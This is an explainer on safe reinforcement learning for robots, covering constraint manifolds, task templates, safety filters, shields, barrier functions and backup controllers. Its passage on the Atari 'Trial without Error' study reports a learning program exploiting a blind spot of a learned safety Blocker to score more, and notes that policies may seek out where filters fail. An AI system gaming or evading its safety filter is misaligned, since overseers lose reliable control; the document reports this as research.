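Liu and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, a robot that starts on the constraint manifold stays on it, and one that starts close enough returns to it. The proof requires the designer to know the constraints and how the robot responds to commands. The constraints must be differentiable, meaning that they change smoothly as the robot moves, and the robot must never be at more limits at once than it has independent commands. Some command within the motors' limits must also satisfy the equation.

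This last condition is the hardest to meet, as the carriage shows. Its policy controls acceleration, which doesn't change the distance to the wall immediately, so a constraint on distance alone gives ATACOM nothing to work with. Liu and colleagues solve this by adding velocity to the constraint. A simple version for the carriage is

speed ≤ κ × distance left

If the carriage approaches the wall at exactly this speed limit, it has to brake at κ times its speed. At 1 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 m/s², κ can be at most 2 per second. But with κ = 2, the speed limit 0.30 m from the wall is 0.6 m/s, so the rule forbids the carriage's starting state, even though the carriage could stop with 5 cm to spare. With κ = 5, the rule permits 1 m/s at 0.20 m, where a crash is already unavoidable. A good constraint has to take the braking limit into account, and Liu and colleagues describe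 constructing such constraints as an open problem.

Kiemel and Kröger's method includes the acceleration and jerk limits in its calculation, which ensures that a valid action will exist at every later step, but only for limits on individual joints. ATACOM can deal with tables, shelves and people, but whoever writes the constraints has to make sure that the robot can always obey them.

Moving obstacles are harder to handle because the robot doesn't control them. The original version of ATACOM accepted only constraints on variables that the robot controls directly. Later versions include the positions of people and objects, if the robot knows or can estimate their velocities. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a simulated robot had to reach a target among ten circling obstacles whose velocities it knew exactly. It succeeded in every episode when the obstacles' top speed was half its own, but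 in only 87% when their top speed was one and a half times its own. In some failures the robot couldn't get away in time, and in others several obstacles closed in at once and left it no safe action. Robohub compares this to predators trapping prey that avoids each of them at every step.

### Shelves, people and air hockey

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested ATACOM on TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with arms. In simulation, the robot reached for targets on a table and inside a shelf, with 34 constraints in each task. It also drove around another robot that did not react to it. The paper compared ATACOM with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a safety layer that corrects the policy's actions using the same constraints. ATACOM performed better in the reaching tasks and had far fewer collisions in the driving task.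 The safety layer did especially badly around the moving robot because it corrected an action only once a constraint was violated.

Learning wasn't always an advantage. In the driving task, ATACOM combined with a simple rule that always heads for the target outperformed the learned policy. With the same rule, though, the robot got stuck around tables and shelves.

The hardest task was to carry an upright cup past a person who reached across the same table. The constraint used a neural network's estimate of the distance to the person's body. The simulated robot had about nine collisions during two million training steps. The team then tested the trained policies on the real robot, using motion capture to locate objects and people. In 25 trials at a shelf, the robot reached each of its two targets 90% of the time and hit nothing. In 25 trials with a person who was looking at a phone, it delivered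 the cup without spilling 96% of the time, again without a collision. These are good results, but 25 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%. The trials also provide little evidence about safety during learning, since the real robot wasn't learning.

The air hockey experiment by Liu and colleagues included learning on a real robot. A KUKA arm had to shoot a puck into a goal while respecting 21 constraints on its joints and on the positions of its hand, elbow and wrist. In simulation, with an accurate model of the robot, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes. The researchers attribute these violations mainly to the low rate of 50 decisions per second and to imperfect tracking.

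The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but in only 12% on the real table. The arm then practised for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. After 500 episodes it performed worse than at the start, because its estimates of future reward still reflected the simulator. By the end it scored 71% of the time, compared with 30% for a conventional planner that hit the puck harder. The largest constraint violation in the evaluation rounds was close to zero.

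A robot that only imitates or only trains in simulation would have stayed near 12%, so this is strong evidence that built-in limits can make practice on real hardware worthwhile. It doesn't show that a robot could learn the task from scratch on real hardware, which the researchers estimate would have taken more than 100 hours. Liu and colleagues also warn that random exploration can strain the motors even when every action respects the constraints, and that safety depends on accurate tracking and perception.

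In another test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a moving target without hitting the walls. ATACOM was safer than a filter that solves a small optimisation problem at each step, and it handled disturbances better. It also needed less computation, but this saved only about seven minutes in a five-hour training run.

Two papers from 2026 develop the method further. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* constructs a constraint manifold for each robot in a group. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on ATACOM's controller to make safe exploration more efficient.

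Rescaling actions causes a different problem for policies pretrained on demonstrations, because it changes the movement that each output was trained to produce. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) addresses this for *flow-matching policies*, which generate a sequence of future actions by gradually transforming random noise. It aligns training with the constraints that the robot will face in use. Its tests on a simulated two-armed robot measure success, the share of safe steps, how smooth the movements are and how far they depart from an expert's.

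### Templates for tasks with contact

*Shared control templates* add task knowledge that equations for joint limits and distances don't include, such as how to pour a drink. Their developers first designed them for people who steer a wheelchair-mounted robot arm with only a few input signals. Abhishek Padalkar's thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), which has the same title as Puze Liu's talk, replaces the person with a learning policy.

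A template divides a task into phases. The robot's hand can move and turn in six ways, but in each phase the policy outputs at most three numbers, which an *input mapping* converts into a hand movement. *Active constraints* limit where the hand can go. Each phase also has a measure of the distance to the next one, and rewarding the robot for reducing this distance can guide its learning.

For pouring, the template has three phases:

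- While the robot brings the flask to the mug, the policy controls only its position. The flask stays upright and above the table.
- Near the mug, the policy still controls only the position, and the template tilts the flask according to the distance.
- During pouring, the policy controls the height and the tilt, but can't move the flask sideways.

Padalkar first tested this on a simulated arm that poured two table-tennis balls into a mug. With one standard learning algorithm and a reward mainly for the final outcome, the robot mastered the task within about 600 episodes when it had a template, but did not master it within 1,400 without one. With a more detailed reward, it needed 250 episodes with a template and about 1,200 without. In a typical training run without a template, 12 to 20% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the reward, compared with almost none when the robot had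 a template.

With another learning algorithm and no template, the robot collided in only 2 to 5% of episodes, because in many runs it learned to hardly move, like the two-joint arm with the 1,000-point penalty.

Using a template, a real arm learned to pour within 65 episodes, or about 16 minutes of movement, without a spill or a collision. Padalkar didn't try training the arm without a template because he expected too many collisions.

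In a second task, the real arm had to press a clamp with five pegs into holes in a table. The robot's grip on the clamp varied slightly, so it had to find the holes by touch. The template fixed the clamp's orientation and kept it inside a box 0.8 cm wide, 0.8 cm deep and 10 cm high. The robot learned the task in about 70 episodes, or 17 minutes, and had no unintended collisions.

The box limited where the clamp could go but not how hard the robot pressed, so Padalkar deducted points for contact force. This penalty clearly reduced the force during training without slowing learning. Without it, the robot also reached a success rate of 100%, but later began to press too hard and fail again. The template prevented dangerous accidents early in learning, while the penalty taught the robot to press gently, which is hard to write as a limit on position.

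Unlike ATACOM, templates have no general safety proof. They protect the robot only if the designer has drawn the boundaries correctly, knows where the objects are and has a controller that follows commands well. But their constraints don't have to be differentiable. Templates also combine knowledge incorporation with external interference. The input mapping determines what the policy can choose, while the active constraints work more like a filter. The software predicts where an action would take the hand and moves that position back if it is out of bounds.

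The main drawback is the design work, which Padalkar admits can be cumbersome for a new task. He argues that a detailed reward function takes similar effort, since the designer of the pouring reward also had to define phases, distances and forbidden movements. If the designer has to write this knowledge down anyway, it is better used as constraints, because the robot doesn't have to break them to learn them. As he puts it, "What is known need not be learned." The argument is convincing for pouring and inserting, where the designer knows the objects' constraints. Padalkar considers templates less suitable for juggling or walking.

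## Overriding unsafe actions before they reach the motors

External interference puts a safety filter between the policy and the motors without changing the policy. Constraint manifolds and templates, by contrast, change what the policy can choose, so the designer has to build them into the learning system.

The main argument for this approach is that the robot stays safe even if the policy is untrained or wrong, because safety depends on a separate filter that is usually much simpler than the policy. An engineer can check the carriage's stopping-distance rule by hand, but not a neural network with thousands of parameters. The same filter also works with other policies and tasks, as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

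### Why the robot stays safe

At every step, the filter predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the filter sends the action to the motors. Otherwise, the backup controller acts for that step.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the robot is in a recoverable state. If the filter passes the policy's action, the next state is recoverable, because the filter has just checked it. If the backup controller acts, the next state is also recoverable, because a robot following a safe path is still on that path one step later. So a robot that starts in a recoverable state will always be in one, and therefore stays safe.

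The proof has five premises:

- The robot starts in a recoverable state.
- The backup controller keeps the robot safe from every state that the filter treats as recoverable.
- The filter predicts the robot's movement correctly, including what happens between two decisions, or errs on the side of caution.
- The filter finishes its calculation before the motors need the next command.
- The constraints cover every harm that matters. A filter that knows about the wall does nothing for the gearbox.

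None of these premises concerns the policy, so the guarantee holds from the first action of the first run, provided the premises are true. *Safe Learning in Robotics* makes the general point that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem description.

The filter relies on a backup controller that can bring the robot into a set of states where it can keep the robot indefinitely. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) specify in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that the controller must do this within a fixed time and without breaking a constraint on the way. For the carriage, these are the states in which it stands still in front of the wall. A state from which only some other, unknown manoeuvre would save the robot doesn't count as safe, so a filter with a poor backup controller treats many harmless states as dangerous.

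### Shields built from logical rules

Some safety rules concern the order of events, such as "never enter the cell while the gate is open" or "after an emergency stop, stay still until somebody presses reset". Engineers can write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed automatically building a filter, called a shield, from these rules.

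For a simple rule such as "never touch the wall", the software can find the recoverable states by working backwards through a model with finitely many states. It first marks every state that breaks the rule. Then it marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The remaining states are recoverable, and in them the shield allows only actions that can't lead to a marked state.

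Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can come before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, which is closer to adding prior knowledge. It can also come after the policy, monitoring the chosen actions and correcting only those that would break the rules.

The backward calculation is practical for a mobile robot on a map with a few thousand cells, but not for an arm with seven joints. Even with only ten values for each joint's angle and ten for its speed, the model has 10¹⁴ states. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* does a comparable calculation for continuous motion. It produces a function that is negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid a violation. Once the function is computed, the filter only has to look up its value. But Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shield-Loco* that the computation grows exponentially with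 the number of state variables and has to be repeated for each new scene.

A neural network can approximate the function instead. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) trains one on a simulated humanoid's camera and lidar data. Approximation makes the method practical for complex robots, but the guarantee then depends on the network's accuracy.

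### The nearest safe action

Switching to the backup controller is a drastic correction if a slightly different action would have been safe. A gentler filter finds the safe action closest to the policy's output. For the carriage, it changes +2 m/s² to −0.95 m/s², the upper end of the safe range, and leaves −1.5 m/s² unchanged.

OptLayer, the remedy that Pham and colleagues proposed after their experiments with collision penalties, does this for a whole arm. If ã is the network's action, the layer finds the action x that solves

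minimise ½|x − ã|²

subject to Gx ≤ h and Ax = b

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem of minimising a squared distance within linear limits. Standard methods solve it quickly. Each row of G and h expresses one limit, and A and b express conditions that must hold exactly. For the carriage, the two rows are x ≤ −0.95 and −x ≤ 2.

On the arm, x is the angle by which each joint turns in one step. A speed limit therefore becomes x ≤ (step length) × (top speed), and a position limit becomes x ≤ (largest angle) − (current angle). Torque limits are linear in x too, once the software has calculated the arm's inertia in its current pose. For collisions, Pham and colleagues limit how fast the distance d to an obstacle may shrink:

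rate of change of d ≥ −ξ(d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min)

Suppose ξ is 0.5 m/s, d_max is 20 cm and d_min is 5 cm. The rule has no effect beyond 20 cm. At 12.5 cm, the arm may approach the obstacle at up to 0.25 m/s, and at 5 cm it may not approach at all. If it is closer than that, it has to move away.

The six-joint arm had 36 constraints on its joints and 20 on collisions. In simulation, none of the policies trained with the layer collided in 7,000 episodes, and the layer added only 4 milliseconds to each step. One of these policies then controlled the real arm. The arm reached the target behind the balloon that the unprotected policy had knocked down, and followed a target that a toy train carried around the balloon. The arm also backed away when somebody moved the obstacle towards it.

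Pham and colleagues also let the real arm learn from scratch, with a cake as the obstacle. The arm trained for six hours without touching the cake and without active supervision. The task was simple, since neither the cake nor the target moved, but overriding the arm's actions protected a real obstacle from an untrained policy, which a penalty can't do.

### Why checking only the next step fails

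An action that is safe for one step can make a later crash unavoidable, as in the example of the coasting carriage. A quadratic program whose only constraint is that the carriage must not hit the wall in the next step can therefore end up with no solution.

If the policy requests +2 twice in a row, the filter passes both requests, and the carriage is then 0.06 m from the wall and moving at 1.4 m/s. Even with full braking, it would cover 0.13 m in the next step, so no action satisfies the rule. The brakes can only reduce the impact speed to 1.3 m/s.

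OptLayer looks further ahead than this, because its collision rule slows the arm down early. But the rule can require a faster slowdown than the torque limits allow, in which case the constraints conflict and no permitted action exists. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* makes this objection to OptLayer. In terms of the induction, the layer checks that an action satisfies the constraints now, but not that it leads to a recoverable state.

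### A correction learned from data

Somebody has to write OptLayer's constraints by hand. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replaced most of this work with a model that a computer learns from recorded movements. The model predicts a safety signal c, such as a position that must not exceed a limit C:

next value of c ≈ c + g·a

Here a is the action, and g is the output of a small neural network that describes how strongly each part of the action affects the signal in the current state. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a short formula gives the nearest safe action:

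λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C) / (g·g))

corrected action = a − λg

For example, suppose a ball is at 0.85 m and must not go past 0.9 m. The policy sets its velocity, and each metre per second moves the ball 0.1 m in one step, so g is 0.1. If the policy outputs 2 m/s, the model predicts a position of 1.05 m. The formula gives λ = 0.15/0.01 = 15 and a corrected velocity of 0.5 m/s, which takes the ball exactly to the limit.

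The formula assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. In a corner, two walls can matter at once, but the filter corrects for only one. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their experiments.

They tested the filter on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship that had to avoid the walls. Neither the ball nor the spaceship crossed a boundary in any of the ten training runs of each task. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough for the model. The model's accuracy was a poor guide to safety. The model predicted better but the filter worked worse when the recorded data came from episodes that repeated a single action instead of constantly changing actions.

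The count of zero violations excludes any that occurred while collecting data to train the model. Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode if the ball or spaceship broke a constraint. Such violations are harmless in a simulator. On a real machine, the method would need existing records of its operation, which the researchers consider common in industry.

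The model also predicts only one step, so the filter needs a margin to allow for inertia. In a corridor one unit wide, the spaceship's filter began to correct the ship's actions 0.05 units before the wall. A fixed margin has to be large enough for the highest speed. The carriage needs 25 cm if it never exceeds 1 m/s, but a metre if it can reach 2 m/s. With the larger margin, the filter would keep the carriage a metre from the wall even when it is barely moving.

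### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on the state. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in the states where the robot should remain, and negative elsewhere. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. With α(h) = κh, the margin can shrink by at most a fixed proportion per second. It can get ever smaller but never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, a quadratic program picks the one closest to the policy's request.

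For the carriage, a good choice of h is the distance left over after full braking:

h = distance − speed²/(2 × braking)

With brakes of 2 m/s², the rate of change of h is −speed × (1 + a/2), so the inequality becomes

a ≤ −2 + 2κh/speed

In the starting state, h is 0.05 m and the speed is 1 m/s. With κ = 5 per second, the filter changes a requested acceleration of +2 m/s² to −1.5 m/s², and with κ = 10 per second it changes it to −1 m/s². Full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h isn't negative, so the filter always has at least one action to choose from.

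With κ = 20, the filter would let the carriage coast, which would make the crash unavoidable. As with ATACOM, the guarantee assumes continuous corrections, but this carriage holds each command for 0.1 seconds.

The distance to the wall alone doesn't work as h, for the same reason it doesn't work as a constraint in ATACOM. Kim and colleagues think the method's main difficulty is finding a suitable h for robots with nonlinear motion and limited motors. One solution, the *backup control barrier function*, calculates h by simulating the backup controller and taking the smallest safety margin along the way.

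### Keeping a way to stop

Predictive filters also look for a safe continuation, but they search for a new one at each decision. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the standard version searches for a sequence of actions. The first action should be as close as possible to the policy's request, and the last should leave the robot in a set of states where it can remain safely. If the policy requests +2 for the carriage, the filter plans one step at −0.95 m/s², followed by full braking until the carriage stops. It carries out only the first action and then searches again.

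*Model predictive shielding* is simpler. It simulates the requested action followed by a fixed backup controller. The action goes ahead only if the simulation stays safe and ends in a safe resting place. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over, so a request for +2 m/s² becomes −2 m/s² instead of −0.95 m/s².

Some filters combine the two ideas. In *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026), a quadratic program with barrier functions computes actions for several robots. A separate check then moves these actions towards the backup action as far as necessary. The proof covers only this check, which always has a solution because it can use the backup action alone, so the quadratic program can fail without endangering the robots.

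Kiemel and Kröger apply the backup idea to robot arms moving among fixed obstacles in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*. At each decision, the software extends the policy's motion with a braking trajectory that stops all joints. It simulates the combined motion in a physics engine and checks it for collisions and excessive torque. If it finds none, the robot executes the policy's motion and stores the braking trajectory, so it always has a tested way to stop. Otherwise, the robot follows the braking trajectory stored at the previous decision.

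They tested the method on simulated industrial arms and on the two-armed humanoid ARMAR-6, which had to reach as many random targets as possible in eight seconds. Without the filter, ARMAR-6 collided in 75% of episodes when it moved at random and in 65% after training. With the filter, it never collided, before or after training, but it reached moderately fewer targets, about 16.1 per episode instead of 18.6, or 17.6 when the reward used planned rather than measured positions.

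With torque limits reduced by 40%, two arms that shared a workspace exceeded them in 84% of episodes when the filter checked only for collisions. Checking torque as well prevented all violations but lowered the number of targets from 8.4 to 6.2.

The filter was supposed to keep the arms at least 1 cm from anything they could hit, but the smallest distance in the tests was about 2 mm. The software checked distances only 100 times per second, and it checked planned positions, which the joints don't follow perfectly. A safety margin has to be large enough to cover errors like these.

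On a real arm, the researchers turned a monitor after training so that it blocked the way to a target. The policy had no information about the change, but the filter braked the arm in time. This required the monitor's new position to be in the simulation.

### Obstacles that move

Braking is a poor defence against a moving obstacle, because the obstacle can hit an arm that has stopped. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a backup policy that moves the arm out of the way. They trained it in simulation and rewarded it for keeping the arm away from moving objects, fixed objects and the robot's own body.

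Before each action, the software simulates the action followed by N steps of the backup policy. If the simulation ends in a collision, the backup policy acts instead. The robot stays safe as long as the simulation matches reality and the software finds a new collision-free backup trajectory at least every N + 1 steps, before the last one runs out.

Kiemel and colleagues tested the filter in three simulated scenes. In the first, a space station and an asteroid circled the arm on fixed paths. In the second, balls flew at it from random directions. In the third, a person reached for random points without paying attention to the arm. The table shows the average time before the arm, moving at random, collided with anything.

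| Filter | Orbiting objects | Balls | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Requested action only | 2.7 s | 3.6 s | 3.7 s |
| Action and 0.1 s of backup | 6.8 s | 10.4 s | 11.1 s |
| Action and 0.5 s of backup | 170 s | 64 s | 63 s |
| Action and 2 s of backup | over 2,000 s | 160 s | 72 s |
| Action and braking | 13.9 s | 21.3 s | 31.9 s |

As with the carriage, checking only the requested action was almost useless. By the time the check predicted a collision, the arm could no longer avoid it. Checking further ahead helped a lot, although it replaced only about 4 to 8% of the actions. Braking prevented every collision with the table and the arm's own body, but moving objects still hit the arm.

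With the person, the improvement levelled off because the software couldn't predict where the hand would go next. When the software was given the hand's future movements in simulation, the arm avoided collisions for over 2,000 seconds. With the balls, the arm has no permanently safe place to go, and even under the backup policy alone it collided after 85 seconds on average.

Simulating more than 0.5 seconds ahead also took too long, because the calculation was slower than the movement it was supposed to check. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained *risk networks* on earlier simulations to estimate the probability of a collision. The networks used only 9 to 19% of the available time. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over. With a lower threshold, the arm collides less often but also gets less done.

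In a simplified version of the scene with the orbiting objects, an untrained arm lasted 855 seconds with a risk network and 36 seconds with OptLayer's quadratic program. The risk network also changed fewer actions, 7.1% compared with 12.3% for OptLayer.

After the arm had learned to reach for targets next to the person, it still collided every 96 to 191 seconds on average, depending on the settings. This is much better than every 3.4 seconds but nowhere near safe enough for a real person. In a different task, throwing balls into moving hoops, the same backup policy and risk network kept the arm free of collisions for over 20,000 seconds, so the collision rate on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. The researchers also ran a reaching policy on a real KUKA arm, assuming that the space station and the asteroid moved as they had in training.

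### A person who blocks actions

A person can also act as the filter, which is useful when nobody can write down what counts as dangerous. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a learning program play a slowed-down game and blocked every action that would have led to a catastrophe, such as entering a forbidden zone. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

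No catastrophe happened in two of the three games. In the third, Road Runner, the player's character could die in many ways, and the Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 50 but did not eliminate them. An earlier version worked well for 16 million frames. Then the learning program learned to make the character wait at the very top of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Dying there let the program repeat an easy level and score more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

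This failure matters for any learned filter, including safety critics and risk networks. A policy that earns more reward by getting past the filter keeps trying new actions and may find situations where the filter is wrong.

The amount of human work is

time per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person had to watch for 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 is the number of observations per attempt at the forbidden action, and it was small only because the untrained program kept attempting that action. Once the program had learned to avoid it, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If attempts had been that rare from the start, the person would have had to watch for about 110 days.

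The method also requires a person who can react fast enough. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the player could still avoid at the last moment, and consider the approach unsuitable for inherently fast tasks. At its starting speed, the carriage travels 0.8 m in 0.8 seconds, so a person would have to recognise the danger long before the carriage came within 0.30 m of the wall.

### Abrupt stops, excessive caution and computing time

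A filter that switches between the policy and a backup controller can make a robot move abruptly. If the carriage's policy outputs −0.9 m/s², just outside the safe range, the nearest safe action differs by only 0.05 m/s², but switching to full braking more than doubles the deceleration. Kiemel and colleagues soften the switch by passing the actions of both the main policy and the backup policy through the rescaling that limits each joint's acceleration and jerk. As a next step, they suggest searching for a safe action near the one the main policy chose.

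Filters can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this caution to filters testing whether the backup manoeuvre would be safe if it started now or in a moment, rather than whether the policy's own plan is safe. Suppose a car is driving in a clear lane, and its backup manoeuvre is to move to an empty lane two lanes over. If another car is in the lane between, starting the manoeuvre now would cause a crash, so the filter intervenes even though the car could keep driving in its own lane.

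A filter called *gatekeeper* avoids some of these interventions by trying different times for switching from the policy to the backup manoeuvre. It accepts the policy's action if the robot can follow the policy for a while and then still carry out the manoeuvre safely. In the simulated highway scene, gatekeeper never interfered, whereas model predictive shielding left the original controller in charge only 67.5% of the time and the backup control barrier function only 60.8%.

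The difference can determine whether a robot finishes its task. Kim and colleagues also simulated a robot in a narrow corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed, and the only refuge was a pocket in the wall. All three filters kept the robot safe. With *gatekeeper*, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then went on to the goal. With the other two, it retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. The original controller, a simple hand-written one, controlled the robot 87.5% of the time with *gatekeeper*, 55.3% with model predictive shielding and 28.8% with the backup control barrier function.

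*Gatekeeper* needs more computation because it simulates many switching times. In the corridor it took about 11 milliseconds per decision instead of 1.3, but running the simulations in parallel eliminated the extra time.

For arms with many joints, computing time is a harder limit. In Kiemel and Kröger's tests with fixed obstacles, checking an eight-second motion for collisions and torque took at most 1.6 seconds for one industrial arm and 4.2 seconds for ARMAR-6. For a version of ARMAR-6 with four arms and 33 joints, the check took up to 12.9 seconds, longer than the motion itself, so a real one couldn't use the filter without a faster computer or coarser checks.

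### Robots that can't simply stop

A walking robot can't safely freeze in mid-stride, so its backup controller must keep it balanced or take a few more steps before stopping. Such a controller is hard to write by hand, so some researchers train one instead. *SAFTER* (2026) mentions a method that learns a neural backup policy to enlarge the set of states the robot can recover from.

Jumping is an even clearer case, because a robot can't abandon a jump once it is in the air. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests three filters on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, whose policy only walks towards the far side of a gap. A filter that only avoids danger rarely gets the robot across. A filter that also aims for the far side often gets it there, but the robot may then fall as it lands or tries to steady itself. The third filter changes the walking actions so that the robot can cross, land and remain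 safe afterwards. It succeeded significantly more often than the other two over 1,000 simulated attempts per filter, and it also worked on the real robot. For a walking robot, then, a state should count as recoverable only if the robot can also stay safe after the danger has passed.

Shirwatkar and colleagues avoid the need for a backup controller by correcting the robot's footsteps instead of its motor commands. Their learned policy receives a target position for each foot and moves the joints to reach it. The filter simulates the next few steps with a full physics model. If the robot would step on or bump into an obstacle, the filter tries hundreds of other foot positions and chooses a sequence that avoids the collision while staying close to the original plan. The policy keeps the robot balanced throughout.

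The policy runs 50 times per second without waiting for the filter, so the filter can run more slowly. On a real Go2, the filter took about 200 milliseconds to plan six footsteps and 400 milliseconds to plan eight. The robot walked through a cluttered area without stepping on the objects in the trials shown, and all hardware runs finished successfully.

More computation made the robot less safe in simulation. Doubling the number of search rounds from three to six produced plans that were better in theory, but the number of time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle rose from about 29 to 46. By the time the longer search finished, the robot had moved and the plan was out of date.

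Even with the best settings, some collisions remained. Most happened while a leg was swinging between two safe footholds, or when the policy took an extra step that wasn't in the plan. The filter controls only where the feet should land, not how the legs move between footholds. Shirwatkar and colleagues give no safety guarantee, and they assume that the position and shape of every obstacle are known. They did not use filters with stronger guarantees because those filters either use simplified models that leave out much of the robot's body or require a set of recoverable states, which is extremely hard to determine for a walking robot.

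## What a robot learns when its actions are overridden

A filter protects the robot whatever action the policy outputs, so the robot can finish training without an accident even if its policy is still dangerous. This doesn't matter if the filter stays in place, because then only the policy and filter together have to be safe. But a designer may want to remove the filter after training, for example because it needs too much computing power or relies on sensors that only the laboratory has. Whether the policy is safe without the filter depends largely on what the learner records when the filter changes an action.

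### Four ways to record an override

A learning algorithm updates the policy from records that contain a state, an action, the reward and the next state. After an override there are two candidates for the action. If the carriage's policy requests +1 m/s² and the filter executes −0.95 m/s², the learner can record either number. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four options:

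- the requested action, +1, with the reward and next state that −0.95 produced
- the requested action with a penalty deducted from the reward
- the executed action, −0.95
- both, as two records: a penalised one for +1 and an ordinary one for −0.95

Recording the executed action gives the most accurate account of what happened, but it doesn't suit every algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms, such as proximal policy optization (PPO), assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy. If the policy draws its requests from a normal distribution with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, then −0.95 is 6.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the policy would almost never choose it. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, can learn from actions that came from elsewhere. But if the records contain only executed actions, the learner has no data on unsafe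 ones. Its neural network has to estimate the value of +1 from the values of safe actions, and no experience corrects the estimate if it is too high.

### Why unsafe requests look alike

A filter that picks the nearest safe action changes requests for −0.9 and +2 to the same action, −0.95, so the carriage ends up in the same state with the same reward either way. If the learner records the requested action rather than the executed one, all requests above −0.95 appear equally good, and the rewards give it no basis for changing a policy whose requests cluster around +1.

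*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses the term *action aliasing* for when a filter turns different requested actions into the same safe action, so the robot can't tell them apart by their results. A robot with several motors loses only part of the learning signal. For example, a filter might limit a mobile robot's speed towards a nearby wall but not along it. The robot can still learn which speed along the wall is best, but not how far its requested speed towards the wall exceeds the limit.

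The filter can even make the policy worse. Suppose −0.95 is the best of the safe accelerations, and the policy's requests scatter around it. Requests below −0.95 brake harder than necessary and earn less reward, while requests above it earn the same reward as −0.95. The policy therefore earns more if it shifts all its requests above the limit, but it would then crash without the filter.

Some methods treat the filter as the last layer of the policy network and calculate how each network parameter affects the executed action. This doesn't restore the signal. The derivative is zero because the executed action stays at −0.95 when the requested action changes slightly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* notes that designers often add terms to the training objective in this case.

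A fixed penalty for each override separates safe requests from unsafe ones, but the robot can learn from the difference only if some of its requests are safe. A policy centred on +1 receives the same penalty every time. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction works better here, because a request for +1 misses the limit of −0.95 by 1.95 and a request for 0 misses it by only 0.95, so the penalty shrinks as requests move towards the limit. Replacing unsafe actions with full braking also creates a difference at the limit, since a policy rewarded for continuing to move does better with −0.95 than with −2. Rescaling the range of actions avoids the problem, because each network output produces a different acceleration as long as more than one acceleration is safe.

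### What standard algorithms converge to

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked out what several algorithms learn in the long run. They extend the Markov decision process with a rule that gives the probability of executing each action, given the policy and the state. The rule can represent a filter, a person who intervenes or a damaged motor. The learner records the executed action.

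*Q-learning* estimates the return Q(s, a) that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)) / N

where N counts how often the robot has taken a in s, and the maximum covers all actions a′ in the next state s′. That maximum takes no account of overrides. It assumes that the robot will be able to take whichever action looks best. Q-learning therefore converges to the best policy for a world without the filter.

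*Sarsa* uses the value of one next action instead of the maximum, and the result depends on which action that is. *Virtual Sarsa* draws it from the policy, before any override, and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the robot actually executes next. It therefore accounts for future overrides, but still chooses the current action as if no override could affect it. For some problems no policy satisfies both of these conditions, but if one does, the algorithm converges to it. *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and seek the one with the highest return when the filter is in place.

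To illustrate the differences, suppose a warehouse robot can take a detour, which earns 2 points, or enter an aisle. In the aisle it can drive slowly for 3 points or fast for 5, but the filter replaces 99% of its attempts to drive fast with a stop, which earns nothing.

| Learner | Route | Request in the aisle | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | Aisle | Fast | 0.05 |
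| Empirical Sarsa | Detour | Would be fast | 2 |
| Evolution strategies | Aisle | Slow | 3 |
| Q-learning that records requests | Aisle | Slow | 3 |

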